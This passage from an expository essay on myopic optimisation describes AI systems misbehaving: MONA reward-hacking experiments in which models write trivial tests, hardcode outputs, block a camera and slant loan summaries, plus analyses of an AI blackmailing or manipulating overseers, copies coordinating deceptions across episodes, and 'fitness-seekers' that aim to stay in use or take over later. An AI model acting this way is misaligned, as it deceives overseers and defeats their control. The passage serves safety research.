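An indifferent system also has no reason to prevent harm. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might blackmail its operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room. It would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards, because it places no value on what happens there. They think a credible threat would be difficult to make, since the operator could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. Similarly, in the laboratory, if a protein would also corrode water pipes and the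 score doesn't include pipes, the selector has no reason to choose a different protein. People have to add the damage to the score or use a guardrail to block the design.

### Incentives within the episode

Counting reward only until the end of an episode does not change the incentives within that episode. Suppose BoMAI receives a reward every minute for an hour. If the operator opens the door after ten minutes, BoMAI loses fifty minutes of reward, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room. It also has a reason to obtain anything in the room that would help during the remaining time. The episode's time limit caps how much BoMAI can gain in these ways, and a longer limit raises that cap.

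The incentive to control present approval is a problem even in a single-step episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme case of a system that maximises approval by altering the overseer's brain chemistry. One possible defence is to have overseers judge an action in a state of mind the action hasn't influenced. But overseers have to learn something about the action to judge it, and anything they learn can influence them. Telling them less makes them harder to manipulate but worsens their judgement.

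Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. They consider this tolerable because people can experiment until they find a procedure that works. For example, a team that discovers an earlier answer was wrong can use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. This approach works only if the wrong answers do no serious damage before anyone finds the mistake.

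A selector that only compares fixed designs has much less opportunity to interfere with its own scoring, because it takes no action until it returns the winner. That opportunity returns if the candidates can act while the selector is rating them. For example, if the candidates are programs and the scoring procedure runs each one to see how well it works, a program that overwrites its own score with the highest possible number will win. A discount factor of zero does not prevent this, because the entire benefit comes within the present choice.

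## Experiments with short-horizon training

An incentive analysis describes what an ideal optimiser has reason to do, but a trained model may behave differently. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore trained several systems with their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), to test whether it prevents reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it.

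MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking, in which a high total reward depends on at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Returning twenty modest proteins to win control of the laboratory's robots would be an example. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a program overwrites its own score.

The method needs only a small change to ordinary training. The system acts through a whole episode as usual. Developers then split the record into single steps, add the overseer's approval to the reward for each step, and run the normal update as though each step were a complete episode, so reward from a later step can't reinforce an earlier one. In the main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues gave this method and ordinary training the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

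### Writing tests, then code

In the first experiment, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Each test paired an input with the output that correct code should return. A fixed copy of the model rated each test from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but did not rate whether the ten tests together covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of those tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues measured the code's actual quality with separate tests that were not used to calculate the reward. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

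The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They think the prompt also affected what the model tried during training, in ways that are hard to trace.

Under both ordinary training and MONA, the model's code improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the model under ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. Ordinary training earned more measured reward over the ten runs, but its code did worse on the held-out tests.

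The reward for the tests had one tenth the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.09, and that the code then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for trivial ones, so it reinforces the trivial ones. MONA credits that step with 0.09 in both cases, which removes the incentive to write trivial tests but adds none to write thorough ones. The MONA model's more varied tests therefore probably came in large part from how it already wrote tests before training. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that models under both methods tried the hack of writing trivial tests, so the MONA model had the opportunity to adopt it.

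MONA does not discourage a different hack in the second step. The code can check which test input it has received and return the expected answer, without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some runs, where the model wrote a long chain of special cases. This single-step hack was not worthwhile under the final reward because the developers' length penalty deducted 0.002 points per character. An extra 300 characters lost 0.6 points, and passing every test earned only 1. The same penalty probably made the multi-step hack more attractive, since returning a list unchanged takes fewer characters than sorting it.

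### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its summary alone. With ordinary training, its decisions relied on information it was supposed to leave out of the summary, even though the summaries passed an automatic check for that information. MONA scored lower, at roughly the best level possible without the information. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times.

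They also checked whether this hack needed both steps by giving the summaries to a frozen copy of the original model, which made the decisions instead. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy did nearly as well as the model in training, so a slanted summary was enough by itself. Later, the trained model did much better than the frozen copy, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had come to depend on each other. Over the course of ordinary training, the hack had changed from a nearly single-step one to a multi-step one.

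### Varying the horizon

The third experiment used a toy world with longer episodes, because two-step episodes leave little room to vary the horizon. The world is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The system earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. People want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the system can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. A second box earns as many points as 100 moves lose, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the hack always increases the total score if there is time to finish it.

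For this world, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate good approval exactly. They found the best policy for the intended task, worked out its expected future reward from every position, and used that figure as the approval. To imitate less reliable overseers, they added random noise. They then computed policies by repeating the update

V(s) ← max over a of E[ r(s, a) + V(s′) ],

where s is the current position, a is a move, s′ is the next position, V is the estimated value of a position and r is the reward including approval. Starting with V at zero, each repetition adds one step of foresight. One repetition gives MONA and 50 give ordinary training, so the horizon could take any value in between.

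With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the system pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When the approval was noisy, systems with short horizons failed to finish the task and needed more foresight of their own. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. The experimenters could find this horizon because they knew what the hack looked like. Developers who don't know this would have to guess the horizon, and Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

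Without any approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But it hacked less than with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be less safe than none. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent and the system needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Larger grids did not change the overall pattern.

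Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network, running ten trials of each method. With ordinary training, the network again learned to block the camera, while with MONA it learned to push in one box. They then used MONA to train a network that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that a system has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one. The test used a small grid, so it doesn't show whether a language model would unlearn a hack in the same way.

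Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates for the neural network comparison. After ordinary training, the system hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. After MONA training, it hacked in 0.0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath took these figures from the original team's released results, so they confirm what the team reported but do not independently replicate it. Heath did rerun the simpler version, which has no neural network.

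Results were inconclusive in another environment, where two systems bid against each other in a series of auctions and each could afford to outbid the other in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the pair to take turns winning at very low prices. The systems tried several ways of coordinating, including covertly signaling their limits through the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training never settled on the hack, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it. The team built the three environments where MONA succeeded to make hacking likely and easy to see. Those results show that MONA can prevent multi-step hacking, but not how often ordinary training would cause it elsewhere.

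### Approval from simulated outcomes

In the main loan experiment, a language model rated each summary without seeing the resulting decision. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that looked more objective. They gave the summary to a frozen decision-maker, which accepted or rejected the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval.

The optimisation was still myopic. The model writing the summary got no credit for its own later decision, and the frozen decision-maker could not learn to cooperate with it. Multi-step hacking still returned, because the model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen decision-maker's choices reflected the information the summaries were supposed to leave out.

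Under the theorem on control incentives, a myopic system can still have an incentive to control its present approval, which in this experiment was the result of a later step. Shortening the horizon removed the link between the summary and the model's own later reward, but the simulation linked the summary to a similar reward through another decision-maker, the frozen model. Because the frozen model's behavior didn't change, the model being trained could learn to exploit it.

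This result matters for any system that scores choices by their predicted effects, because a discount factor of zero does not remove later results already included in the score. For MONA to work as intended, the overseer has to approve steps based on whether they seem useful, not whether they turned out to be useful.

### Six ways to construct approval

The full ranking of approval methods by Farquhar and colleagues has six places, roughly from safest to least safe.

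| Place | How overseers produce the approval | What it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They predict whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Steps in plans that they could carry out |
| 2 | They predict how useful the step will be if the system carries on | Steps whose usefulness they can see |
| 3 | They ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Hacks that the predictor foresees but does not point out |
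| 4 | They finish the task themselves, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and use the result | Hacks that they might complete without noticing |
| 5 | They let the system finish the task in a simulator and use the result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6 | They let the system finish the task in reality and use the result | Any hack that ordinary training would reward |

The main language-model experiments used approval of the second type, and the frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the rest of the order by reasoning and left it for others to test.

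In a first attempt, Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera world with the predictions of two small classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best of these systems never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, and Heath points out that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The best system had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run.

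The classifiers also needed examples of hacking. Experimenters can easily provide these in an environment where they know the hack, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that people can't recognise. Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, so the loan experiment is still the main evidence about the effects of that kind of approval.

### The cost in performance

A MONA system will usually earn less measured reward than one under ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise the total. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to make MONA worthwhile.

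They also prove that the loss has a limit in one idealised case. Suppose an expert has a fixed way of doing a task, and the approval for each step is the reward the expert could expect to collect from the next position onward. MONA then picks the step a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[ V_expert(s′) ],

where V_expert is the expected total if the expert takes over. The system can always copy the expert's next step, and it does something else only if that scores at least as well. Repeating this at every step gives a total at least as high as the expert's. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, although ordinary training can usually improve on it further.

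Longer steps would recover some of the lost performance, but they would also allow more complicated hacks within a single step, so each step has to stay small enough for overseers to judge.

### Where a predictor-scored selector fits

The laboratory's selector is closest to third place in the ranking, because its scores come from a strong predictor. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the danger with the loan task. Traders in a prediction market might notice the forbidden information in a slanted summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reinforce the hack. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with a reader of their own summary of the work who objected that perhaps no single person would understand a strategy that a market favoured.

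As the predictor becomes more accurate, its forecast gets closer to the result of a simulation. People carry out whatever design the selector returns, so a score that forecasts the final result also forecasts what they will do. This resembles the case where overseers can complete a hack without noticing.

Suppose the laboratory scores each protein by the predicted probability that "the plastic sample will weigh half as much after 30 days". Protein C digests plastic and has a 0.6 chance of making the statement true. Protein D digests almost none, but it makes the surface brittle, so pieces wash away when staff rinse the sample before weighing it. If the predictor accounts for the rinse, it may correctly give D a probability of 0.9, and the selector will return D. The false success depends on both the protein and the rinse, and the staff don't realise they are contributing to it. Biologists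 who rated the proteins by how well they should digest plastic would have preferred C.

The laboratory could ask the predictor how much plastic the protein will digest instead of what the sample will weigh. An accurate predictor would then give D a low score. But somebody has to notice that weight is the wrong measure, and this is harder when the forecast depends on a process nobody in the laboratory understands.

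The selector keeps part of MONA's protection. As long as the forecast leaves out the selector's later choices, it gains nothing from them, so it has no reason to return D now to win more trust next month. But it loses the restriction to strategies that people can follow. The laboratory could restore that restriction by scoring each protein on biologists' judgement of whether its mechanism makes sense. This would move the selector up to second place, but it would also lower the scores of proteins that work well for reasons nobody can yet explain.

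## How the removed incentives can return

A selector with a discount factor of zero has no reason to give up some of this month's score for a better one next month, but the behaviour this removes can come back. People decide which selectors to keep, and they may rewrite a selector to plan further ahead if that saves experiments. A selector that is a trained network may also reason about its copies in other rounds, or may have learned an aim its developers never intended.

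### Keeping the selectors that did well

A laboratory that runs many selectors will eventually compare them and keep the best. If it compares their results over several rounds, it favours selectors whose early choices improved later results, even when every selector maximises only its score in the current round.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this effect in a small game modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, with a program's past self as the other player. In each round the program either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its choice in the round before.

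| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Each defection adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. A program that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A myopic program should still defect, so a program that mostly cooperates fails the test.

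Krueger and colleagues first trained learners with a discount factor of zero, and these almost always passed. They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trained 10, 100 or 1,000 learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of learners from the top 20 per cent. When populations were large and intervals short, the learners often failed, although the discount factor in their own training was still zero.

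Ordinary training compares two actions in the same situation, where defecting is always half a point better. The outer loop compares whole learners, and each learner's reward also depends on what it did in the previous round. Suppose every learner in a population cooperates and scores 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 1/2 in the first round, so the outer loop copies it. After that round, each defector scores −1/2, so the outer loop begins to replace defectors with cooperators.

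Learners cooperated even when the outer loop ran after every round and used only the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its latest reward is higher. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards over an interval, which produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. An outer loop can therefore undo myopia either by adding up rewards over time or through the correlation between a learner's present and past choices.

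Another of their tests involved only predictions, with no actions. The learner had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate guess was zero for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but made the next round easier. Ordinary training again passed the test, but training with the outer loop often failed.

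The laboratory could produce the same effect without training. In the earlier example, protein A scores 0.80 and protein B scores 0.70, but the laboratory learns enough from B to raise next month's best score from 0.80 to 0.95. Suppose the laboratory tries a hundred selectors with slightly different scoring formulas, one of which adds a bonus for proteins unlike any tested before. That selector picks B and collects 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.65 over two months, while a selector that picks A collects 1.60. If the laboratory keeps whichever selector led to the best research programme, it keeps the one with the bonus.

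The laboratory would probably be glad of that result. But another formula might happen to favour proteins that only the selector's own software can refine. Teams using that selector would find it hard to switch, so their projects would run longer and produce more results. The laboratory would keep this selector too, although its code has no term for later rounds.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the laboratory selects. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training needed large populations and short intervals to produce cooperation. A laboratory that compares three selectors once a year is far from those conditions, but a company that automatically tunes thousands of selectors for its customers would be closer.

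More capable learners may also be more prone to the effect. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders to predict which articles people would click. The simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic and that users who dislike what they see visit less often. When an outer loop compared 20 recommenders every 10 steps, the predictions became accurate sooner, but the users also changed faster, and their interests changed more. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. At lower accuracy, users changed less with the outer loop than without it.

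Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, the next to arrive gets the benefit. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners in one setting still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It didn't help in the news simulation, probably because the copies had diverged and needed different recommendations. Research projects also diverge, so rotating selectors among them might fail for the same reason. The laboratory could instead start every selector from the same records and compare them on a single round, so that none gets credit for what an earlier choice set up.

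### Planning experiments ahead

A laboratory may also lengthen the selector's horizon on purpose, because choosing one experiment at a time can waste experiments. Suppose it has two experiments left to find out whether the pocket or heat makes its protein slow, and each theory has a probability of one half. It can test the "wider pocket only" design, which would yield 0.531 bits of information. It also has a dye that always turns red for one fault and blue for the other, but nobody knows which colour means which fault. Trying the dye on a protein with a known fault would show this, but would give no information about the slow protein.

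| Plan | Information after one experiment | Information after two |
|---|---|---|
| Test the wider pocket twice | 0.531 bits | 0.742 bits |
| Calibrate the dye, then use it | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The figure of 0.742 assumes that the two pocket tests err independently. They agree 82 per cent of the time, which leaves the laboratory almost certain of the answer. When they disagree, the results cancel out and the laboratory is as uncertain as it was before the tests.

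A myopic selector tests the pocket first, because that test would add 0.531 bits and calibrating the dye would add none. In the next round, repeating the pocket test would add 0.211 bits and calibrating would still add none, so it tests the pocket again. It would never calibrate the dye, however many rounds it had, because another pocket test always adds a little information. A selector that plans two experiments ahead calibrates first and gets the full answer.

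The laboratory could solve this problem without lookahead by adding the colour code to the list of things it wants to know. Calibrating the dye would then be worth one bit immediately, and a myopic selector would do it first. But somebody has to notice that the colour code matters. Lookahead is attractive because this can be computed from the predictor's model of the experiments.

The practical gains from looking further ahead are less clear. Much of the evidence comes from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next experiment. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, notes that practitioners mostly use myopic rules because they are easy to compute. To look further ahead, the program has to predict possible results, update the model for each one and then work out what it would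 choose next, which is often intractable even for two steps. The tutorial suggests that this may be worth the extra computation when very few experiments can be run. *FigBO* (2025), which proposes a way to include an experiment's later effects with less computation, likewise attributes the limited use of non-myopic methods to their complexity and the computation they require.

*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares one-step and two-step rules on the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many small peaks around one high peak. Expected improvement scores a candidate by how much it is expected to beat the best result so far. The knowledge gradient scores a candidate by how much testing it is expected to raise the best value the model predicts anywhere. The table gives the best value found after 100 experiments, averaged over ten trials. The highest possible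 value is 0.

| Rule | 5 variables, one step | 5 variables, two steps | 10 variables, one step | 10 variables, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | −16.56 | −16.87 | −19.29 | −19.69 |
| Knowledge gradient | −5.58 | −5.19 | −5.74 | −7.61 |

Looking a second step ahead helped in only one of the four comparisons, and that gain of 0.39 was within the margin of error. Changing the one-step score from expected improvement to knowledge gradient gained 11 points with five variables and more than 13 with ten. On this problem, a laboratory would have gained much more by including the value of learning in a myopic score than by adding lookahead to a poor one.

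Other results are more favourable to lookahead. The same paper's non-myopic method trailed the one-step knowledge gradient on the ten-variable problem until about the 82nd experiment, but led by 0.69 by the 100th. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) studies how many experiments to run before the model starts choosing them. On a grid of 1,331 possible experiments, with 50,000 simulated searches for each setting, looking two steps ahead reduced the harm from a poor choice of the number of initial experiments. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

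Laboratories that can run many cheap experiments therefore have little reason to give up myopic selection. The pressure to give it up is greater where each experiment takes months and the budget covers only a few. That pressure will also grow if cheaper computing removes the main obstacle to non-myopic selection.

The incentives that a longer horizon restores depend on what the selector simulates. In the earlier example, an honest design scores 10 and another scores 9 but wins the selector more computers, which add a point to each later round. If the selector counts one further round at full weight, the designs tie at 20 points. If it counts two, the design that wins the computers leads by 31 to 30. But the two-step rules in Bayesian optimisation simulate only how results would change the model and the next choice. They have no variable for the laboratory's computers or its trust in the selector,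 so they restore the incentive to seek knowledge but not computers or trust. The laboratory would no longer exclude those other incentives if it asked a general predictor to forecast everything that would follow from a design, including how well the selector would do next month.

### Reasoning that links one round to another

Certain kinds of reasoning can lead a system to act for the benefit of other episodes, even if its objective counts only the present one. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes three of them, beginning with the example of the button that gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode.

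If the system in every episode presses the button, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If none presses, each gets 0. Suppose the system knows that its predecessor was a copy of itself and reasoned in the same way. It can then infer that its predecessor made the same choice it makes now. Not pressing therefore looks 9 points better in the present episode, although it cannot change what the predecessor did. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

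In the laboratory, the selectors used in successive months could reason like this if they were capable enough. Each would return a modest protein to preserve people's trust for the next, and would expect its predecessor to have done the same. A series of myopic selectors could then carry out the long deception that would otherwise need a far-sighted one. Xu and Hubinger admit it is unclear what the copies would be trading for in a real case. They suggest continued existence, or a small chance of deployment with a very large benefit.

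A system may also be uncertain which episode it is in. Xu and Hubinger change the button so that pressing it takes 10 points from every system after step 1,000. If the system assigns a probability p to being past that step, its expected reward from pressing is 1 − 10p, so it refrains when p is above 10 per cent. Its objective still includes only its own reward, but it may be one of the systems that lose points.

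They give a second example with two myopic players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the game swaps the players' actions, each can expect (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, because it earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively in training in case it turns out to be the one that benefits.

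The third kind of reasoning is counterfactual mugging, named after a puzzle in which a reliable predictor flips a coin and, because of how it landed, asks you for money. Had it landed the other way, the predictor would have given you a larger sum if it expected you to pay in the present case. In Xu and Hubinger's version there are two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the present system +1. DEFERENCE gives the present system -1 and the system in the previous episode +10. A system that takes its existence as given should press STOP, which leaves it 2 points better off. But the earlier system may have simulated its successor to decide whether to let it exist, and the present system could be that simulation. If so, pressing DEFERENCE makes its existence more likely. A deployed model that reasoned like this might keep serving the aims of earlier versions of itself.

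Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of choosing that ignores all such considerations. A system that followed it would always defect against its copies, break any deal of this kind, never reason about which episode it was in and refuse counterfactual muggings. It would also never turn itself into a different kind of reasoner or build one. Causal decision theory, which rates an action only by what it causes, meets most of these conditions but fails the last, because a system using it could often do better by switching to another theory. One reader objected that it would be alarming to depend on keeping very capable systems foolish in selected ways.

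An explicit selector satisfies most of the conditions on the list without any theory, because it only compares numbers and keeps the largest. It can't rewrite itself, and it has no beliefs about copies, simulations or what month it is. It could still return a program that reasons about these things, if that program had the highest score.

Krueger and colleagues found one case in which simple code was not safe from this kind of link. They ran Q-learning, a method that keeps an average of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average, in the same game with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the program settled into mostly cooperating. The game's rewards suggest that when the average for defecting rose above the average for cooperating, the program began to defect and earned 1/2 once, then −1/2 repeatedly, until the average for defecting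 fell and the program went back to cooperating. Averaging rewards that depended on its own earlier choices was enough to make the program behave as though it had reasoned about its past self.

This happened only when the experimenters gave the program a false memory of a bad result from defecting and began the game as though it had just cooperated. Without these steps, it always learned to defect. Context swapping also prevented the failure in every run.

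The laboratory can avoid this problem by choosing carefully where its scores come from. If it scored each type of protein by how well the whole programme had gone in months when the selector picked that type, the averages would mix the protein's own effect with the effects of earlier picks. The wording of a question to the predictor can cause a similar problem. "If the selector returns this protein, how much plastic will all our selectors remove?" could lead the predictor to infer from one choice what similar selectors are choosing elsewhere. Asking what one protein will do to one sample avoids that inference.

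For trained systems, much depends on the training method. Another reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches reward-seeking systems to defect in such games, because it reinforces whichever action earned more. Selecting among whole policies, as Krueger's outer loop does, could instead lead them to cooperate. In that case, a laboratory that keeps successful selectors would encourage the kind of reasoning that a single round of training discourages.

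### Aims that training did not specify

A trained selector may pursue something different from what its developers rewarded. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines one family of such aims. It uses "fitness-seekers" for systems that want whatever leads training to favour them. One might want a high reward for the current episode, another might want only its present action to earn a high return, and a third might want developers to keep using it.

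Systems with different goals could be hard to distinguish during training. Suppose that developers train a network to propose informative experiments by marking its proposals. Whether the network's goal is to find informative experiments, to get high marks, or to remain in use, it will make nearly the same proposals as long as the marks are accurate. But if proposing a less informative experiment would keep the network from being replaced, a network with the goal of remaining in use has a reason to propose it, even though nobody rewarded it for staying in use.

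Redwood Research considers such aims plausible because they are simple and work well across many tasks. A system with a hidden long-term plan has to reason that good behaviour now serves the plan, and training may gradually remove reasoning that never changes what the system does. This is a reason to expect short-sighted fitness-seekers over long-term schemers, though Redwood says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers of any kind will arise.

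*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can learn to pursue what a grader rewards. The paper tests saved versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It trains two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents imply that the grader prefers one style of code while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies' code differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader over the people.

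This tendency rose from the early versions to the late ones, while the model's preference among the other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. The gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points for this model, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, so these results do not show how far ahead the models' aims extend.

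A model that cares only about the current episode can still plan far ahead if it treats a long period as one episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. A model that treats its entire deployment as one episode could have years to gain power for the sake of a single reward at the end. Redwood suggests that MONA might help produce models that care only about the return on each action. Such a model would have to take over through a single action, which would be nearly impossible, but MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to care only about the return on each action.

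Attempts to remove fitness-seekers could also make the remaining ones harder to find. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward now should reveal itself by accepting, if it believes the offer, while a model that wants to stay in use should decline. If developers discard every model that accepts and train again, they select for models that decline. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of outer selection, and here the developers act as the outer loop.

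A model's goals may also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that one copy of a model might adopt a long-term goal, either by chance or because it was given a very ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. Long-term goals have an advantage in spreading because a copy that cares about the future has a reason to pass on its goal, unlike one that cares only about its current reward. A selector that starts each round without notes from the last would give such a goal fewer ways to spread.

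A more speculative possibility is that someone could reward a present action much later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research discussed this in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* According to Redwood Research's summary, whoever ends up in power could use few resources to reward past actions that helped them, or could run simulations in which models receive such rewards. A model that expected this might help them without ever hearing from them.

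A discount factor of zero may not prevent this, because the late reward still counts towards the present choice. Suppose an ordinary proposal gets a reward of 1, and another gets 0.9 plus a 1 per cent chance that someone will later add 100. The second has an expected reward of 0.9 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.9, so a model that maximised the reward for this choice, whenever it arrived, would choose the second. A model that also ignored rewards far off in calendar time would not. Redwood calls this threat plausible but "quite uncertain", and warns that much of its wider analysis could be wrong.

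### Explicit selectors and trained selectors

An explicit selector cannot develop learned aims, because nobody trains it. It also cannot reason about copies of itself, although scores drawn from its own past choices can produce similar behaviour. Lookahead would be visible in its code as a term for later choices. Outer selection is harder to rule out, because a bonus in the scoring formula looks the same whether someone chose it for a good reason or kept it because it had led to good results over several years. To tell the difference, the laboratory needs a record of how it arrived at the formula.

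All four routes are open to a trained selector, and learned aims could still reach an explicit one through its predictor's scores.

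## Search pressure on the chosen design

Even if the laboratory has closed all of these routes, so that its selector counts only the present choice, the selector may still score a million proteins before it returns one. Search pressure is how strongly a selection procedure favours the highest-scoring designs. It ranges from none, when the procedure picks at random, to the most possible, when the procedure always finds the exact maximum.

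### Bits and divergence

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the designs that score at least as well as the one the selector returned, and divide by the number of possible designs. This gives a share, and the optimisation power in bits is

log₂(1 / share).

Each extra bit of search pressure halves the share of designs that score at least as well as the chosen one. If the selector rates a million random proteins and returns the best, typically about one protein in a million scores at least as well, which is about 20 bits. Finding the single best of all 20^100 sequences in the running example would be log₂(20^100), or about 432 bits.

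The figure describes the result of a search, not the work that went into it. If each position in the protein contributed to the score independently, the selector could find the exact maximum with about 2,000 ratings by trying all 20 amino acids at each of the 100 positions in turn. Picking the best of 2,000 random proteins would give only about 11 bits. Positions in real proteins interact, so a search that gradually improves promising candidates will usually reach a result between these two.

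Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and depends heavily on the size of the search space. If the laboratory made its list of possible designs a thousand times longer by adding useless sequences, the same protein would score about ten bits higher. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same set of designs.

People who train language models more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the probability P(d) that the selector returns a design d with the probability Q(d) that a random draw would produce it:

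D = E_P[ ln( P(d) / Q(d) ) ].

Here E_P is the average over the designs the selector returns. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. To find the divergence for the best of N random candidates, rank all designs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random draw is equally likely to land at any rank u, while the best of N has the density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

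For a million candidates, this is 13.8 − 1.0 = 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits. That is slightly below 20 bits because the best of a million sometimes falls outside the top millionth of designs. For an exact maximum over the protein sequences, both measures give 432 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if there are two equally likely outcomes, always returning the better one only doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when the selector is unlikely to draw the same candidate twice, as when it draws a million proteins from 10^130 possible ones.

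A low divergence doesn't guarantee a gentle search, because divergence is an average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a formula for a selector that usually behaves normally but occasionally returns one extreme design. If it picked a protein at random 999 times in 1,000 and returned the exact maximum the other time, its divergence would be only 0.3 nats. Divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists the bound with P and Q swapped as N − 1 − ln N, which is nearly a million nats for a million candidates.

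### What selection does to errors

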